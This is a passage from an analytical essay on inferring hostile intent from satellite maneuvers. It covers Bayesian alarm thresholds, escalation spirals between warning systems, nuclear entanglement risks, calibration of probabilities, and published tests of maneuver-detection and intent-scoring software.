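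Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, shows that a threat can be believable even if making it requires no sacrifice, because it risks damaging the wider relationship, and a less resolved state may not want to take that risk for a bluff. By the same reasoning, an operator's explanation of an approach deserves some weight if a lie would damage a relationship that the government values. This reason for trust was weak between Washington and Moscow in late 2026, when their relationship was already badly damaged.

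Proving peaceful intent is even harder. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, concludes that states can reveal benign motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. Inspection satellites do not meet the first condition. An operator could show good faith by giving up fuel or keeping its distance, but it would be less able to protect its own satellites.

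### What observers bring with them

When behavior reveals little about intent, an observer's conclusion depends largely on prior beliefs. In an essay on misperception, Jervis proposed that the more ambiguous the data, the more an actor's existing theory shapes the interpretation. For example, if one analyst starts with a 1% probability that an operator is hostile and another starts with 20%, an approach with a likelihood ratio of 3 will raise their estimates to 3% and 43%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same track, but the first will probably just file a note and the second alert a senior officer.

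Designers also build such prior beliefs into a program when they label past approaches as hostile or benign and decide whether a satellite's nationality should count. Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organizational interests affect which indicators observers find credible, so a country's political leaders and its intelligence agencies may watch for different things. If a military space command writes the specification for an intent score, the score may reflect what that command usually measures, such as distances and engine burns, and leave out the state of diplomacy.

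### Plans that change and operators who deceive

Even a correct reading of intent can go out of date. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, since "minds can be changed, new leaders can come to power." A satellite may arrive to inspect its neighbor, stay for five months, and then be ordered to jam it when a war begins. Its original approach would have been the same if that order had never come. Many military plans are also conditional, so a government may have sent a satellite without having decided whether to use it as a weapon, which leaves no settled intention for software to find.

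Operators can also learn what triggers an alarm. If it sounds when a satellite comes within 10 km, an attacker can wait at 12 km until the last moment. Suppose that, as a result, only 10% of hostile operators set off the alarm, while 30% of peaceful operators, who have no reason to hide, still do. An alarm would then lower the probability of hostility from 1% to about 0.3%. Pattern-of-life software has a related weakness. If a satellite drifts past its neighbors every month for two years, the software may classify its approaches as normal and fail to flag a hostile one.

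The opposite trick is to set off the alarm on purpose. A government that flies nineteen harmless approaches before a hostile one teaches the defender's staff to disregard these alarms, and it learns how they respond. This takes a lot of fuel in low orbit, but an operator in the geostationary belt could manage it. Keeping the software's workings secret helps against both tricks, although an opponent can learn a good deal by maneuvering and watching the defender's response. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender sets an alert rule first and the attacker then adapts to it.

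### The security dilemma and reciprocal fear

In practice, both sides watch each other's satellites, and each has to consider how its own precautions look to the other. Jervis uses the term "security dilemma" for the problem that the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes, but that navy could also cut off Germany's colonies and trade, whatever the British intended. Similarly, a satellite that a country sends to guard another of its satellites can also make other countries less safe.

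The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether mutual fear of this sort could by itself lead to war. His analysis first appeared in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), and then as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). It begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, or that the other fears being shot.

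Schelling modeled this as a game. Each side receives 1 if neither attacks, h if it carries out a successful surprise attack, −h if it suffers one, and 0 if both attack at once. Each also has some known probability of attacking when it should not, through error, irrationality or a hidden preference for war. A rational government will hold back as long as the other side's probability is below 1 − h. This limit is 50% if a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, and 10% if it is worth 90% as much.

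Fear does not build up gradually between two fully rational and informed players. If both probabilities are below the limit, neither side has a reason to strike and both know it, so worrying about the other's worries adds nothing. If either is above the limit, both attack. Schelling found that fear compounds only when a side responds to danger by becoming more likely to attack by mistake, as nervous people and governments with imperfect warning systems do.

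For a given warning system, raising the chance of recognizing a real attack also raises the chance of mistaking a seagull for a bomber and starting a war. When the danger of attack seems to grow, it is rational to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. But this increases the other side's risk of being attacked because of a false alarm, which gives it reason to adjust its own system in the same direction. The process settles only if the product of the two sides' reactions is less than 1, where a side's reaction is how much its false-alarm risk rises for each unit of increase in the other's.

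Jervis classes attack-warning systems as purely defensive because they cannot invade anyone. Schelling's model shows how they can still endanger a neighbor if a false alarm leads to an attack. In the same model, some innovations that reduce false alarms at a given level of detection can still lead both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms.

Both sides in the model would gain by agreeing to make their systems less sensitive. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because a system's sensitivity is set by a rule for future decisions, which no inspector can see. The same is true of an alert threshold stored in software. Schelling suggested that the richer side might instead pay to improve the other's system.

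### Two warning systems watching each other

An alarm about a satellite usually leads to another maneuver, not to war, so an escalation loop in orbit would be a series of maneuvers. In a hypothetical case, a Chinese satellite drifts toward an American communications satellite to inspect it. American software gives the approach a high intent score, and the Space Force sends a GSSAP surveillance satellite to observe. Chinese software records an American military satellite, possibly armed, closing in on a Chinese one, and Chinese controllers move a second satellite in to guard the first. The American software now detects two Chinese satellites maneuvering together near American spacecraft, and the score rises again, although each government has only taken precautions.

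The mistake in this sequence is to treat a reaction as unprompted. If 90% of hostile governments would send a guard when a foreign satellite closed in, and 80% of peaceful ones would do the same, the guard's arrival has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and is almost worthless as evidence of hostility. But the software needs a record of its own side's maneuvers to calculate this. A commercial program that relies on the public catalog may not have one, because the catalog omits classified American satellites. The program would then have data on the Chinese response but not on the American move that caused it.

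Whether the loop grows depends on how strongly each side reacts. Let a be the average number of extra maneuvers that the American side makes for each Chinese one, and b the number that the Chinese side makes for each American one. If a and b are both 0.5, one extra maneuver leads to half a maneuver in reply, then a quarter, and so on, so the disturbance dies out after a total of two. If both are 1.2, each reaction is larger than the one before, and the tenth involves about six maneuvers.

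Whether a spiral starts depends on the product of a and b, as in Schelling's model. A government that reacts at 1.5 will not start one if its rival reacts at 0.5, because the product is 0.75, which is less than 1. One side can therefore stop the loop without any agreement if it holds back enough to offset the other's overreaction.

The product rises when responses are themselves approaches, when software counts reactions as new evidence, and when tension is high. Tension may matter most, because governments lower their alert thresholds when they expect trouble. A product that has stayed below 1 for years could therefore rise above it just when war seems likely. Limited fuel lowers the product, as do responses that do not require moving closer, such as a telephone call or a telescope observation from the ground.

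Automation can make each round of reactions shorter without necessarily making either side react more strongly. At two days per reaction, ten reactions take almost three weeks, and somebody will probably notice the pattern, but at two hours each they are over in less than a day. A human check between alert and maneuver slows the loop, and may also weaken it if the person asks whether the other side is merely responding.

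The known encounters suggest that the loop of reactions stops on its own in peacetime. The 2022 encounter between USA 270 and two Chinese satellites, for example, ended after one round. There is no comparable record from a war or an acute crisis between space powers, although researchers have produced spirals in simulations.

A third country might also start the loop deliberately. Schelling cites work by Arthur Lee Burns on wars provoked by an outsider through an act whose source is uncertain. Such a country could maneuver an unidentified satellite near an American one during a dispute between the United States and China. This is one reason accurate identification matters even when intent remains unclear.

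### When the target warns of nuclear attack

The consequences of a misreading depend heavily on which satellite is involved. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), Posen warned that a conventional war could turn nuclear without anyone intending it. Acton, Li and Zhao extend this concern to equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (2018). American early-warning satellites, for example, would detect a nuclear strike but can also alert defenses against conventional missiles, which gives an opponent in a conventional war a reason to attack them.

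Acton and colleagues describe three ways in which such an attack could escalate. First, the country that loses its satellites may fear for the survival of its nuclear forces and prepare to use them, which analysts call crisis instability. If the United States attacked Russian warning satellites, for instance, Moscow might start the launch sequence for its long-range missiles so that it could fire them at very short notice. Second, the country may wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack is about to follow, which is called a misinterpreted warning. Third, it may believe that it must act at once, before it loses the ability to limit the damage from a later nuclear war. Acton and colleagues call this danger the damage-limitation window, and they think that even a perceived threat to the satellites might be enough to raise it.

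An accurate intent score can still mislead. If China moved to disable an American warning satellite so that its conventional missiles could get through, a score of 0.95 for "hostile" would be right. But the score would not show whether the maneuver was meant to support a conventional or a nuclear attack, which is what a president would most need to know.

New weapons may make the problem worse. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) expects that if the United States deploys long-range hypersonic gliders with conventional warheads, Russian and possibly Chinese early-warning satellites will also be used to detect them and so become more attractive targets. Acton's simplest remedy is to make military and civilian leaders aware that an attack on dual-use equipment may have a conventional motive. Acton and colleagues add that leaders who think inadvertent escalation is unlikely make it more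 likely, because they prepare less for it in peacetime and are more inclined to assume the worst in wartime.

These studies deal mainly with attacks during a conventional war. A peacetime approach leaves the satellite working, so the owner can still see whether missiles are coming and has much less reason to act in haste.

### Capability, position and time

Supporters of automated warning can accept most of this and reply that a defender does not always need to know intent. Software can measure a satellite's position, estimate its remaining fuel, and calculate how soon it could reach its target. *Convex Pursuit-Evasion Games for Spacecraft Proximity Operations on Circular and Elliptical Orbits* (Iskender, 2026) takes this further by treating an encounter as a game between an inspector and a target trying to keep its distance. It calculates a number called an escape certificate. If the number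 is negative, the target can stay outside a chosen distance whatever the inspector does, within the limits of its engines.

An operator with such a result can stay calm about an approach without knowing its purpose. But the guarantee holds exactly only for a version of the game in which both sides fix their maneuvers in advance, and it depends on knowing what the inspector's engines can do. Keeping a distance that prevents a collision also doesn't protect a satellite from jamming or eavesdropping.

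Such margins have a broader value because, as Jervis argues, a state that can survive a surprise attack does not have to act "at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace." After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, while Austria had strong powers on its borders and felt that it had to intervene early. Similarly, a military with many spare satellites can wait for clearer signs of intent, while one that depends on a few irreplaceable satellites will feel pressure to act early.

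Early notice provides some of the same freedom. With several days' warning, an operator can point more sensors at the approaching satellite, ask its owner for an explanation, move important traffic to other satellites, or prepare a small evasive burn. These steps have few downsides if the approach turns out to be harmless, so they make sense even when the probability of hostility is only 3%. Most also give the other side's software nothing alarming to record. Sending an armed escort would be a poor response, because the escort's approach would look to the other side like the start of an attack.

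A satellite's ability to damage another is a bad basis for stronger responses. Almost any satellite with fuel and a way to steer has that ability, so a government that treated every such satellite as an attacker would be responding to inspection satellites, repair craft and its rivals' guard satellites.

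## Setting an alarm threshold when attacks are rare

A warning program scores each maneuver, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be to trigger an alarm. The choice is hard because hostile approaches are rare, and when harmless ones far outnumber them, even accurate software will produce mostly false alarms.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a detector catches 95% of hostile approaches and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones, and one approach in 1,000 is hostile. Among 20,000 approaches, 20 will be hostile, and the detector will flag 19 of them. It will also flag 999 of the 19,980 benign ones. Only 19 of the 1,018 alarms, about 2%, are true.

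Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The detector's likelihood ratio is its detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate, 95/5 or 19, so an alarm turns odds of 1 to 999 into 19 to 999. If a crisis raises the share of hostile approaches to one in 20, an alarm from the same detector turns odds of 1 to 19 into 19 to 19, and is correct half the time. If no alarm sounds, the odds fall by a factor of 19, leaving a chance of hostility of about 1 in 19,000 in peacetime and 1 in 360 in the crisis.

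People who judge such cases by intuition tend to ignore the base rate, the share of all events that are hostile. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out how this base rate affects software that detects intrusions on computer networks. A small office might produce a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a program that caught every intrusion would have to flag no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

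At such low base rates, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. In the satellite example, catching every hostile approach instead of 95% would leave the share of alarms that are true at about 2%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%, but a rate that low is hard to achieve. More than twenty years after Axelsson, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100. At that rate, about 9% of the satellite alarms would be true.

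Watching more satellites can make alarms less reliable. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that alarms become unreliable once the expected number of false ones is comparable to the expected number of true ones. A program that checks 10,000 satellites a day and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 will raise ten false alarms each day, however few attackers there are. Checking the whole catalog, which supporters of automation value, therefore requires a much lower false-alarm rate than watching a few suspicious satellites.

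### When two detectors agree

A second detector with the same error rates can help a great deal. If the detectors' errors are independent, alarms from both multiply the odds of hostility by 19 twice, which gives odds of 361 to 999 and raises the probability to about 27%. Errors are independent here if a benign approach that fools one detector is no more likely than any other benign approach to fool the second.

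If two detectors share the same flaw, they will always sound together, so the second alarm leaves the probability of an attack at 2%. Partial overlap is nearly as bad. If the second detector wrongly flags half of the benign approaches that fooled the first, its ratio drops from 19 to 1.9, and a second alarm raises the probability only to 3.5%.

Programs from different companies can share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.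 All nine were wrong on 51 items, which would be expected to happen less than once if the judges were independent.

Those tests did not involve satellites, but programs that interpret maneuvers could also make the same mistakes as one another, because many use the same public element sets and their designers learn from the same few incidents. Agreement among the different vendors' modules in Welder's Arc, for example, means little if they all rely on the same faulty track.

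Using different kinds of sensors helps rule out false detections, but not misreadings of real maneuvers. A radar and a telescope are unlikely to show the same nonexistent maneuver, which is why missile-warning crews look for dual phenomenology, confirmation from two sensors that work on different physical principles. But a repair craft that flies like an attacker will look suspicious on both.

### Choosing between false alarms and misses

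Schelling's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms applies to any alert threshold. Engineers show this trade-off on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. *Cost Curves* (2006) notes that such a plot, unlike a single summary figure, preserves all the information about a classifier's performance.

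The table below gives four points on one such curve. They come from a model in which the scores of benign and hostile approaches follow two normal distributions of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the 95% and 5% used above.

| Benign approaches flagged | Hostile approaches caught | Alarms that are true if 1 in 1,000 is hostile | Alarms that are true if 1 in 20 is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
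| 20% | 99% | 0.5% | 21% |
| 5% | 95% | 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 83% | 8% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 37% | 97% |

At the strictest setting, a peacetime alarm is much more likely to be correct, but the system misses 42% of attacks. Only better data or better software can reduce false alarms and missed attacks at once.

Developers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hostile approach scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The area here is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, but it doesn't reflect the base rate. Because hostile approaches are rare in peacetime, 98% of alarms at the 5% setting are false.

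### How likely an attack must be before acting

The best threshold depends on what the defender would do after an alarm. Let p be the probability that an approach is hostile, F the cost of responding to a benign approach, and M the cost of failing to respond to a hostile one. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and waiting has an expected cost of pM. Responding is therefore better when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

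Elkan (2001) derives a general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and points out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. An evasive burn uses fuel whether or not the approach is hostile, so M should be the loss that the burn would prevent, minus the fuel.

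Suppose that failing to respond to an attack means a loss of 1,000 units, roughly the value of the satellite. If an unnecessary evasive burn means a loss of 10 units, the threshold for a burn is 10/1,010, or about 1%. An unnecessary telephone call to the other operator might lose only 1 unit. Even if a call would work just one time in ten, so that failing to make it loses 100 units on average, the threshold is 1/101, also about 1%. Disabling the approaching satellite is irreversible and could start a war if the approach was harmless. If that mistake means a loss of 9,000 units, the threshold is 90%.

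A peacetime alarm has a 2% chance of being true, which is enough to justify making the call and burning fuel, but not disabling the approaching satellite. Burning fuel after all 1,018 alarms would cost about 10,000 units and save 19 satellites worth 19,000 units in total. Disabling the approaching satellite every time would save the same 19 satellites but cost about nine million units.

In the crisis, a single alarm raises the probability to 50%, far below the 90% needed here to justify disabling the satellite. Two independent detectors that agree would raise it to 95%. But if the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the probability is only 66%. A commander who wrongly assumed that the detectors were independent would attack when waiting was the better choice.

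A single "hostile" label cannot serve responses with such different thresholds. Elkan notes that standard classifiers in effect apply a label at a probability of 50%. If the probabilities are right, the label will never appear in peacetime, even when two independent detectors agree, so no one will make the telephone call that a much lower probability would justify. In a crisis, the label will appear at 50%, and a commander may take it as grounds for an attack that requires 90%. A program that reports the probability itself lets officials apply a separate threshold to each response.

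Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, show that an alarm threshold can be very low. They modeled the warnings available before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, assigning a loss of 1 to an unexpected strike on the Hawaiian island of Oahu and a loss of 0.00001 to an alert. The model recommends an alert for Oahu on December 2, 1941, five days before the attack, even though it gives a strike on Manila Bay a far higher probability.

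The result is highly sensitive to the costs used in the model. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of what American commanders thought, so they chose these costs from their own sense of history. Their model also assumes that an attack will eventually come, so an alert can be premature but never false. Satellite operators can't assume this, since an approach may never lead to an attack.

### Checking whether probabilities are right

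The threshold formula works only with trustworthy probabilities. According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, developers can apply it directly if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. A model is calibrated if events it gives a 10% probability happen 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) distinguishes this from a weaker standard, which requires only that the average forecast match the overall rate of events.

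A reliability table tests calibration by comparing stated probabilities with what happened. Suppose the developers of the detector trained it on equal numbers of hostile and benign approaches. It would then state a probability of 95% when it raised an alarm and 5% when it did not. Over 20,000 real approaches, the table would look like this:

| Stated probability of hostility | Approaches | Hostile | Observed share |
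|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,018 | 19 | 1.9% |
| 5% | 18,982 | 1 | 0.005% |

The program ranks approaches well but greatly overstates the danger. Elkan gives a correction that, in odds form, multiplies the stated odds by the real base-rate odds and divides by the base-rate odds in the training data. Here, odds of 19 to 1 become 19 to 999, which gives the correct probability of 1.9%. The correction is valid only if hostile approaches look the same in reality as they did in training, and benign approaches do too.

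The Brier score summarizes the accuracy of probabilities in one number. Brier (1950) devised it for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Its common modern form is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), although Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2. If the true probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe.

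When attacks are rare, however, the Brier score barely distinguishes a useful program from a useless one. The uncorrected detector scores 0.0475, and the corrected one scores 0.00098. A program that always gave a probability of zero would never warn of an attack, yet it would score 0.00100, almost as good as the corrected detector. A program that gave every approach a probability of 0.1% would be perfectly calibrated but equally useless. Brier recognized the general problem and wrote that good forecasts must also use extreme probabilities often.

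### Learning without confirmed attacks

Developers cannot fill in a reliability table for real attacks because the public record holds roughly 50 unrequested approaches and no known attack. By comparison, an example in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) uses 500 labeled cases in ten groups. Solar flares are also rare, but forecasters have far more data. *EVEREST* (2026), a flare-forecasting study, tested its model on 71,625 periods without a flare and 104 with one. Even so, its reliability analysis uses 15 groups, which leaves an average of about seven flare periods per group, too few for a precise check.

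The record of approaches does not establish how often they are attacks. A run of 50 approaches without an attack has a 95% chance of occurring if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and a 61% chance if it is 1 in 100. This evidence barely favors the lower rate, but the probability that an alarm is true is 2% at the lower rate and 16% at the higher one.

Statisticians can estimate the probability of an attack even when none has been observed. In the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated how often leaders would launch missiles after a serious false warning. They found no applicable case for a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Starting from the same assumption, 50 approaches without an attack give an average estimate of 1.9% per approach. Another standard starting assumption, the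 Jeffreys prior, gives 1%, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption chosen. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* concedes that figures based on so little evidence "may be fuzzy." A warning system should therefore show a range.

Simulations can supply unlimited examples, and they work best for physical questions. *GURU* (2026) describes a program trained on 200,396 simulated records to distinguish an orbit with no maneuver, a change of altitude, and a maneuver with high delta-v. The laws of motion determine what each of these looks like. Results can still deteriorate outside the simulator. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) reports that entrants in a contest to identify satellites' patterns of life had trouble moving from mostly simulated training data to noisier real data.

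Simulated intent is much less reliable because programmers must decide how an attacker behaves. In *Leveraging Orbital Dynamics with RF Signal Features*, Boumeftah and Kurt (2025) generated 3,600 encounters, divided equally into benign, covert and threatening. They set the jammer to be active about 6% of the time in benign cases and 77% in threatening ones. A program that learns to separate these groups learns the designers' definition of a threat, and a real attacker who stays quiet until the last moment would not fit it. The program also learns from data in which one encounter in three is threatening, whereas real attacks are rare.

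Artificially balanced data cause similar problems in other fields. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews a popular method of creating extra examples of a rare class and concludes that training on balanced data makes the probabilities for that class too high. Recalibrating afterward does not always correct them. Adjusting the alert threshold catches as many rare cases as balancing does, without distorting the probabilities. None of the 71 experimental studies in the review reported a measure of calibration.

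Experts can label real approaches or write realistic scenarios, using diplomatic and technical knowledge that a simulator lacks. *AstroMind* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) uses American military doctrine and more than 74 past incidents to define 29 types of satellite behavior, and provides 133 scenarios for testing language models. But matching expert labels shows only that a program agrees with experts, who may all be wrong or may disagree, as they did about the May 2026 approaches to ICEYE-X36. The mix of scenarios also differs from reality. Nearly a fifth of those in *AstroMind* involve non-cooperative activities such as attacks and surveillance, while only two show ordinary station-keeping, the small burns that hold a satellite in place.

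Developers can also forecast a proxy, a related event that happens often enough to check. A program might estimate the chance that a satellite will come within 10 km of another in the next week, and developers could check its calibration against a few years of tracking data. These forecasts are useful for planning, but a close approach is not an attack. If the program correctly gives an 80% chance of a close approach and one such approach in 1,000 is hostile, the chance of a hostile approach is 0.08%. A display that labeled the result "threat: 80%" would overstate the danger by a factor of 1,000.

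A sensible design would separate what developers can measure from what they must assume. They can estimate the false-alarm rate from approaches they have good reason to think were benign. Without attacks, they must assume a detection rate, but errors in that assumption do less harm. If the detector caught only half of hostile approaches, a peacetime alarm would be true 1% of the time instead of 2%. The program could then show officials how the probability that an alarm is true changes with the base rate of hostile approaches: 2% at 1 in 1,000, 16% at 1 in 100, and 50% at 1 in 20.

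### Raising the odds in a crisis

The assumed base rate of attacks should rise in a crisis. If a government has mobilized its forces and threatened its rival's satellites, an approach by one of its spacecraft is more likely to be hostile than the same approach a year earlier. Keeping the peacetime rate would lead to more missed attacks.

But a crisis also changes how peaceful satellites behave. Governments send more satellites to inspect their rivals' satellites and guard their own. If this raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%, the detector's likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 4.75. With one approach in 20 hostile, only 20% of alarms would then be correct, down from 50%. An unnecessary attack may also do more harm in a crisis, because the other side is more likely to retaliate, and this raises the threshold for disabling a satellite.

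In missile warning, a higher starting probability can take the place of evidence. The appendix by Barrett and colleagues quotes the nuclear-weapons analyst Bruce Blair on NORAD, the American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. In effect, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. In a tense period, intelligence could already be positive, so a false alarm from a single sensor could be enough. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated that if the superpowers were ready to launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50% of the time during a lengthy crisis.

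Missing data can have the same effect. According to Blair, NORAD would have treated an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. That is reasonable only to the extent that attacks cause outages more often than ordinary faults do. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat missing signals more carefully. In their model, they use the Japanese carriers' radio silence as evidence of where the fleet might be, but account for the chance that the American listening stations were not working.

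The danger is greatest when the higher starting probability comes from the warning system's own earlier alarms. In the peacetime example, one alarm raises the probability from 0.1% to 2%. If an analyst then starts from 2% and the same program flags the same approach the next day, the calculation gives 27%. A third alarm raises it to 87% and a fourth to 99%, which is above the threshold for disabling the satellite. If all four alarms came from one misleading feature of the approach, the correct probability is still 2%.

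This double counting can be hard to notice. An alarm may lead a commander to raise the alert level, which another program then uses as a measure of tension. An intelligence report may repeat the program's finding without naming the program, and an ally may pass the same finding back as its own. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat dependent sources as a single source. A space command could do the same if it recorded the source of each piece of evidence and based the starting probability on information that did not depend on the alarms, such as troop movements or diplomatic messages.

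Repeated alarms deserve extra weight if each responds to a new action that a peaceful operator would be unlikely to take. Kosmos 2612's successive burns in the fall of 2026 did not meet this condition, because an inspector would have needed them as much as an attacker would.

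## Tests of software that detects maneuvers and scores intent

Software can detect most satellite maneuvers if sensors watch the satellite closely enough, and researchers have measured how often it reports maneuvers that never happened. Tests of software that scores intent are much weaker. They rely on simulated attacks or on real approaches that ended peacefully, and most do not show how often the software would flag a harmless approach.

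### How software detects a maneuver

A tracking program uses a satellite's last known orbit to calculate where the satellite should be if its engine has stayed off, then compares that position with the next observation. The two always differ somewhat because both the orbit and the observation contain errors. The program reports a maneuver when the difference is larger than those errors could plausibly cause.

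If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 km, for example, about 13% of comparisons will show a gap of at least 1.5 km by chance, but only about one in 16,000 will show a gap of at least 4 km. A program that checks a satellite every minute makes 1,440 comparisons a day, so even a 4 km threshold would produce a false detection about every 11 days for each satellite.

Zhou, Armellin and colleagues (2025), in *Maneuver Detection via a Confidence Dominance Maneuver Indicator*, point out that thresholds set by hand are difficult to tune and may not carry over from one situation to another. Their program searches the range of orbits that fit the earlier data for the one that best fits the new observation without a maneuver. If even that orbit fits badly, the program flags a maneuver. A refined version repeats the test at many confidence levels, so nobody has to choose one. In simulations of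 spacecraft between the Earth and the Moon, the refined version was right up to 99.33% of the time, but that figure doesn't separate missed maneuvers from false detections.

### Small burns and false detections

Han, Choi and Kong (2026) report the two kinds of error separately in *Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection*. They simulated four telescopes in low orbit that measured the direction of a geostationary satellite every minute for 400 minutes. The satellite made one burn after two hours in some runs and none in 500 others.

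Many programs of this kind estimate whether a satellite is coasting or has maneuvered. Han and colleagues found that errors arise when the program's current estimate affects the measurements it then uses as evidence. The estimated probability of a maneuver can rise when none has occurred, or the program can miss a real burn because it has already adjusted its forecast to fit it. This resembles the double counting of alarms in a crisis. Their remedy is a separate forecast that always assumes the engine is off and doesn't use the main program's estimate until that program has declared a maneuver. The program detected 80% of 1 m/s burns along the direction of travel with this separate forecast, while an otherwise identical program without it detected 2%.

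| Size of burn | Detected, along the direction of travel | Median delay | Detected, sideways | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 12% | 210 min | 36% | 103 min |
| 1 m/s | 80% | 107 min | 98% | 42 min |
| 3 m/s | 100% | 9 min | 98% | 9 min |
| 10 m/s | 100% | 4 min | 100% | 4 min |

The program also declared a maneuver in 3% of the runs without one. An older design with fixed settings did so in 11% of those runs but detected only 6% of the 1 m/s burns, so its detections were not evidence of a burn that small.

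Even 3% is a high rate for routine use, because each run included only about six hours of scored tracking. At that rate, a program monitoring 500 geostationary satellites would report nearly 60 false maneuvers a day. According to Han and colleagues, such satellites typically make a burn to hold their position every one or two weeks. For 500 satellites, that is 35 to 70 real maneuvers a day, so false reports would be about as common as true ones. Each false report could also cause the program to replace a good estimate of the orbit with a worse one.

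Few satellites get such close attention. Ground telescopes can detect burns as small as a few centimeters per second by geostationary satellites, but hours or days may pass between observations of the same satellite. An operator who relies on these telescopes may therefore learn about even a large burn too late to respond.

These tests need no opinion about hostility. The researchers decided when the simulated engine fired, so they knew which detections were correct.

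### Learning a satellite's habits

A program that can recognize maneuvers can also learn which ones are normal for a satellite. In *Learning Satellite Pattern-of-Life Identification*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a dataset from an MIT laboratory that covers six months of simulated and real tracks for 1,900 objects. At each point, separate labels for east–west and north–south movement show whether a satellite is holding its position, and with what type of engine, or has begun to drift or changed its drift.

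The program starts with a random sequence of labels and refines it step by step to fit the satellite's recorded positions. This helps prevent implausible results, such as a satellite that switches between drifting and holding its position every few hours. The results depend heavily on the quality of the data. The original dataset gives a position every two hours, while the public element sets arrive 13.7 hours apart on average, with some gaps of more than a week. Ye and colleagues had earlier tried a method based on physical rules, which was accurate in tests but failed in practice when the time between observations varied.

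No label in the dataset means "hostile." A pattern-of-life program can report that a satellite has departed from its usual pattern, but someone then has to find out why. Ye and colleagues mention malfunctions, cybersecurity threats and unauthorized activities as possible reasons. Ordinary changes are also common. The objects in the dataset changed their east–west pattern an average of 1.69 times each, so an alarm for every such change would go off about 18 times a day.

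The tracking company Slingshot Aerospace developed a program called Agatha for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Agatha looks for satellites that behave differently from the rest of a large constellation, and the company trained it on simulated constellations. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from a satellite's behavior to the goals that would explain it. Little about Agatha's performance is public. The approach makes sense for constellations of hundreds of similar satellites, where one with a hidden purpose might stand out. It would be much less useful for a craft such as China's SJ-21, which has no similar satellites to compare it with.

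### An alert policy as a game

*Detecting Satellite Maneuver Intent Using Game Theory*, a 2025 paper by He, Brown and colleagues with US Air Force funding, presents a method aimed at inferring a satellite's purpose without any training examples. It describes a game between a defending satellite, Blue, and a possible attacker, Red. At first Red has no orders to attack. The order comes at a time that neither side can predict, and only Red's operators learn of it, so Blue has to infer it from Red's movements. The game accounts for the fact that a satellite's purpose can change long after it arrives, which many programs do not.

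Blue commits to an alert policy, and Red, who knows the policy, picks its best response. An alert stands for a precaution such as evasive maneuvers. It makes a strike less likely to succeed, but Blue can stay on alert for only a limited total time. In one version of the game, the chance that a strike succeeds is the share of some recent period that Blue spent off alert. If the period is ten hours and Blue was on alert for five of them, the chance is 50%.

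Red has limited fuel and wants to strike soon after the order. It also pays a penalty for loitering near Blue, which represents the political cost of provoking another country. If Red hits Blue after the order, its payoff is

chance that the strike succeeds × discount for delay × discount for loitering

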